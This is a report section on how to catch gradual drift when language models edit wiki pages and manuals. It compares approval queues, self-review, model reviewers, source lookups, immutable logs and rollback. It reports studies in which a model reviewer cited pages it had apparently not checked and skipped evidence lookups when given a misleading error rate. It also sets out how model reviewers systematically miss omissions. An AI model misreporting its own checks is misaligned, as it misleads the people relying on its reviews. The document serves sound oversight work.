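The study by Tran and colleagues is strong evidence that approval can keep vandalism and obvious mistakes away from readers, but weaker evidence that it can prevent drift. They counted an edit as bad if another editor undid it, and an editor who doesn't notice the loss of a word like "usually" won't undo the change. The edits also came from people, before language models were in common use.

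Approval rules can miss model edits if they exempt experienced editors. On German Wikipedia, an editor with at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments, could publish without approval, so a model using that editor's account would also bypass review. A company could prevent this by requiring approval for every edit a model wrote, whoever submitted it.

The main drawback is delay. The median wait for edits by unregistered users was two hours on German Wikipedia, which had almost 20,000 reviewers, and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, which had about 2,400. Corrections wait in the same queue, so a reader could see a known error for another two weeks.

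Approval also has to fit the way editors already work. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) describes why many Wikipedia communities resisted FlaggedRevs, the software that lets reviewers approve edits. Reviewers had little reason to check edits where readers saw the unapproved version by default. On English Wikipedia, which uses a narrower system, Pending Changes, some editors objected that pages received this protection only after frequent vandalism. The Wikimedia Foundation has paused new installations of FlaggedRevs since 2017 because of technical problems and staffing costs.

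### Asking a model to check its own work

The easiest way to review an edit is to have the model that made it look again, but this often doesn't help. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had five models and a group of people answer questions in three tasks, then reconsider their answers. People improved on all three, with average accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions rising from 83% to 88%. No model improved on every task, and all five made larger errors the second time when estimating the rating that went with a film review.

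Tao and colleagues also tried up to five passes on the mathematics questions. Almost all of any gain came from the first revision. Most of the models were from 2024, but GPT-5.2 also dropped slightly on its second pass, from 84.2% to 83.1%.

Part of the decline on film reviews came from a prompt that invited the model to disagree with the earlier answer. A neutral prompt reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

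Outside information was more useful. All five models became more accurate, by 1 to 7 points, when a program told them only whether each answer was right or wrong. Much of the gain came from the models leaving correct answers alone. The tests used short questions rather than documents, but for a wiki, giving the model the result of a source check would probably work better than asking it to look again.

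Some models will still fail to make the repair. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote texts that had to follow rules such as an exact word count. After each attempt, a program listed every remaining violation. With up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size did not reliably predict success, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%.

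Jiang and colleagues tested length and wording, and found that in failed attempts the model often repeated an earlier text word for word, after which it was much less likely to succeed. Editing software could detect such repeats and alert a person. The tests did not cover facts, but the results suggest that the best current models have more trouble finding errors than acting on a precise list of them.

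### What model reviewers miss

Estimates of how many errors model reviewers find vary widely. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a best detection rate of only 27% on 115 papers with one planted error each.

*ProReviewer* and Litvak's study tested different models on different errors, and *ProReviewer* counted an error only if the review listed it as a weakness. Some systems recorded an error in their notes but left it out of the review. Litvak's higher figures also lack a count of false alarms, so a system could have scored well by criticising almost everything.

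Combining several models helps because each misses some errors that others catch, but they can all miss the same kind of error. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

Fox and colleagues tested this weakness with 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was correct, and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered. The judge, a model that also had the transcript of the consultation, gave each note a verdict or a score. Eight versions of the judge preferred the correct note to one with added or altered content 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they preferred the correct note only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

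Rewording the question or asking it several times changed how many notes the judges flagged, but didn't make them usefully better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note did help. One method that did this flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper method, which did everything in a single request, flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes and 6.2% of the complete ones.

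Reviewers could check a manual the same way, by listing the facts in the last approved version and looking for each one in the new version. This would still miss many omissions. Both methods failed when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere, so they might miss an exception dropped from a safety procedure if the page's summary still mentioned it. The standard judges ran with reasoning switched off, and current models given more time to reason may do better.

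### Opening the source

Lijo tested how much an AI reviewer's ability to catch errors depends on checking the evidence. Each draft gave nine financial figures for three companies, and some drafts had one wrong figure. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine.

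In another test, 30% of the drafts contained an error, and the reviewer chose how many lookups to make. When it knew the error rate, it missed no errors. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts contained an error, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the drafts still had a wrong figure after review. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected it.

Warning the reviewer that the 3% figure was unverified did little good. In 26 of 40 reviews, it repeated the warning and checked nothing. The prompt had also penalized each lookup, so the reviewer was following a sensible rule with bad information. Software that requires every lookup would stop the reviewer from skipping them, at least for pages with few enough claims.

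*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) reports an earlier test in which a model checking data against research papers did much worse. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved all 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, and gave page numbers to support its verdicts. In two cases it cited a page for text that had nothing to do with the paper. A page number is therefore poor evidence that a model has checked the page, and a record of each lookup, which Lijo's software kept, is much better.

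The source must also be intact. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026), two small models judged claims using articles by professional fact-checkers. Shah then altered details in the sentences most relevant to each claim. On false English claims, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 80% to 22% with the milder alterations and to 17% with the more severe ones. Deleting relevant sentences at the milder level reduced it only to 56%.

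A better model might not solve this problem. If someone has altered the evidence so that it supports a false claim, a model that follows the evidence will accept the claim. The same could happen in a wiki if a model checks pages against summaries that another model wrote. LLM-Wiki's test for unsupported facts used such summaries, which it called source digests.

### Reconciliation with an unchangeable record

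One safeguard is to keep the evidence where no editor can rewrite it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the notes that AI agents keep. The agent can revise its working notes but can only add to a separate log of the original observations. At regular intervals, the system checks the notes against the log and corrects any drift.

If each revision adds an error of at most ε, the total can reach T × ε after T revisions without reconciliation. Reconciling every N revisions limits the error that builds up in between to N × ε. With an ε of 0.1%, 200 revisions without reconciliation could add 20% error, but reconciling every ten revisions would limit the new error to 1% between reconciliations.

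The proof assumes that reconciliation never leaves more than a fixed amount of error. A reviewer can catch most new errors and still not meet this condition. Suppose a reviewer reconciles the page after every ten edits, and those edits add five errors. If each reconciliation removes 80% of the errors on the page, the number left settles at 1.25, because 20% of 6.25 (1.25 old errors plus five new ones) is 1.25. But if the reviewer always catches four of the five new errors and always misses the fifth, a dropped hedge, the page has 20 errors after 20 reconciliations.

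Rebuilding the whole page from the log would remove these old errors, but a full rewrite could also introduce new omissions.

Lam and colleagues also propose a set of protected core facts and a check that rejects any update contradicting them. The check could block an edit that changes a time limit from 30 minutes to 3, but not one that deletes a warning, since a deletion contradicts nothing. They acknowledge that checking every update slows the system down and that a strict check may reject real changes, such as a user's new address. The paper reports no experiment, so it is unknown how well any of this works in practice.

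A wiki's version history is only part of such a record because it preserves earlier versions of the page but not the web pages or test reports they relied on, which may change or disappear. Saving a dated copy of each source would fill that gap. A checksum, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, can then show whether the copy has changed.

### Citations, protected passages and rollback

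A claim-level citation points to the exact passage that supports a claim, rather than to a whole report or book. If the citation includes a short quotation, a program can confirm that those words appear in the saved source. A person then only has to judge whether they support the claim.

In Lijo's model, claim-level citations reduce κ, the time needed to find an error. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 1, q† falls from 0.85% to 0.17%, so fewer errors get through. But citations take time to write and can't reveal a missing claim, and no study appears to have tested whether they reduce drift.

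Automatic tests can compare two versions of a page and list every change to a number, a unit, a "not" or a word such as "may", "only" or "except". In the server example, this test would have flagged the first edit. It takes little computing power, but editors have to read the alerts, most of which will flag harmless changes. A test written for one kind of document is likely to be more reliable than a general similarity score, as it was in the long editing tests.

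A stricter practice is to protect certain passages, so that the editing software blocks any change to them unless a named person approves it. This suits safety warnings and legal limits, but it makes them slower to update. It also doesn't protect the text around them. If someone changes the heading above a warning from "All models" to "Older models", the warning applies to fewer models even though its wording hasn't changed.

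Rollback, which restores an earlier version, repairs damage that a reviewer has already found. It is simple if the reviewer finds the error at once. But if a model damages a page in edit 3 and nobody notices until edit 40, restoring version 2 also discards the 37 later edits, some of which were probably good. A limit on consecutive unreviewed edits reduces this loss by forcing a review before too many changes pile up.

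### What a check after every round trip could achieve

The long editing tests by Laban and colleagues give a rough idea of how much regular checks could help. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of runs had at least one critical failure, a drop of 10 points or more in the reconstruction score, over ten round trips. If the risk p were the same on every round trip and each were independent, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.38

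p = 1 − 0.62^(1/10) ≈ 0.047

or about 4.7% per round trip. Now suppose a reviewer checks the document after each round trip, catches 80% of critical failures and restores the previous version when they find one. The chance of an undetected failure falls to 0.2 × 4.7%, or about 0.93%, per round trip. Over ten round trips it is

1 − (1 − 0.0093)¹⁰ ≈ 0.09

or 9% instead of 38%. Repeating each rejected edit adds a little risk, because the new attempt can fail too, and brings the total to about 9.3%.

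The result depends heavily on the reviewer catching 80% of failures. If the reviewer caught only 30%, about the same share of errors as the physicians caught, the total would be 28%. With two reviewers who each caught 80% and whose mistakes were unrelated, it would be about 2%. Two models that both overlook omissions would do much worse.

The assumption that the risk is constant is also doubtful. The table compares it with the actual share of Gemini's runs that had a critical failure by each point.

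| Round trips | If the risk were always 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 13.4% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 21.3% | 26.6% |
| 7 | 28.4% | 33.9% |
| 10 | 38.0% | 38.1% |

The first round trip had a 6.5% risk of damage. Among runs still undamaged after seven round trips, the risk was only about 2% for each of the last three. The tasks had begun to repeat by then, and the surviving documents were probably easier to edit. A team with limited time should therefore check most carefully when a model attempts a new kind of edit.

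The calculation assumes that the reviewer has only one chance to catch each failure, as when someone reads only the latest changes. A reviewer who compares the document with the approved version every time has another chance at each later check. If these chances were independent, about 1.2% of documents would still contain an undetected failure after ten round trips. That figure is surely too low, because whatever hid an error the first time will probably hide it again.

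False alarms could also make an 80% catch rate hard to sustain. At a 4.7% risk, 1,000 round trips produce 47 failures, and the check catches about 38 of them. If it also flags 6% of the 953 clean round trips, it raises another 57 alarms. Most alarms would then be false, and reviewers might start to dismiss them.

The same arithmetic can set a limit on unreviewed edits. To keep the chance of a critical failure between checks below a, a team can allow at most

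n = ln(1 − a) / ln(1 − p)

round trips. With p at 4.7% and a at 10%, that is two round trips, or four edits. If p were 0.1%, which may be closer to the risk of a small correction, it would be 105. Neither limit takes account of smaller losses, such as a change from "may" to "is", which never count as critical failures.

### Ranking the practices by evidence and cost

The table begins with the practices that have the strongest evidence. The practices in the last six rows are plausible, but nobody appears to have tested whether they reduce drift in reference documents.

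| Practice | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before publication | Tested on 17 Wikipedia editions; hides bad edits by people, but its effect on subtle changes is unknown | Median waits from two hours to 13 days |
| Source check of every claim | Tested in Lijo's small experiment on financial figures; caught every planted error | One lookup per claim, and saved sources |
| Listing facts, then looking for each one | Tested by Fox and colleagues; found 25% to 37% of omissions | False alarms on 3% to 6% of complete notes |
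| Reading the final text | Tested on physicians; they caught a quarter to a third of errors | A full reading each time |
| Asking a model to reconsider its own work | Tested by Tao and colleagues on short questions; little or no gain | Cheap, but may give false reassurance |
| Automatic tests for numbers and qualifying words | Reliable for the words they cover; share of drift caught unknown | Writing the tests and reading the alerts |
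| Comparison with an old approved version | Can reveal gradual change that separate approvals miss | Sorting drift from legitimate updates |
| Limits on unreviewed edits, with rollback | Supported by arithmetic | Interruptions and lost good edits |
| Reconciliation with an unchangeable record | Supported by a proof with doubtful assumptions | Storage, delay and repeated checking |
| Claim-level citations | Should make source checks faster | Extra work for every new claim |
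| Protected passages | Prevent direct changes, but not changes to their context | Slower updates |

The practices would be in a different order if they were ranked by their likely usefulness against drift. Approval before publication is supported by the best study, but a reviewer who read only the latest difference each time could still have approved all four changes to the server rule. Comparing the current version with an old one would have exposed the problem in seconds, though there is hardly any direct evidence for this practice.

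Review can also cost more than it saves. When Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check a smaller model's drafts, none of which contained an error, the process cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the drafts itself.

A team can find out whether it can safely check fewer edits by counting how many in a row pass a thorough check. If k edits in a row pass, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/k. Showing that fewer than 1% of edits contain a serious error therefore takes about 300 checked edits in a row without one. The count applies only to that model and that kind of edit, so the team has to start again if it switches models or begins asking for full rewrites instead of small corrections.
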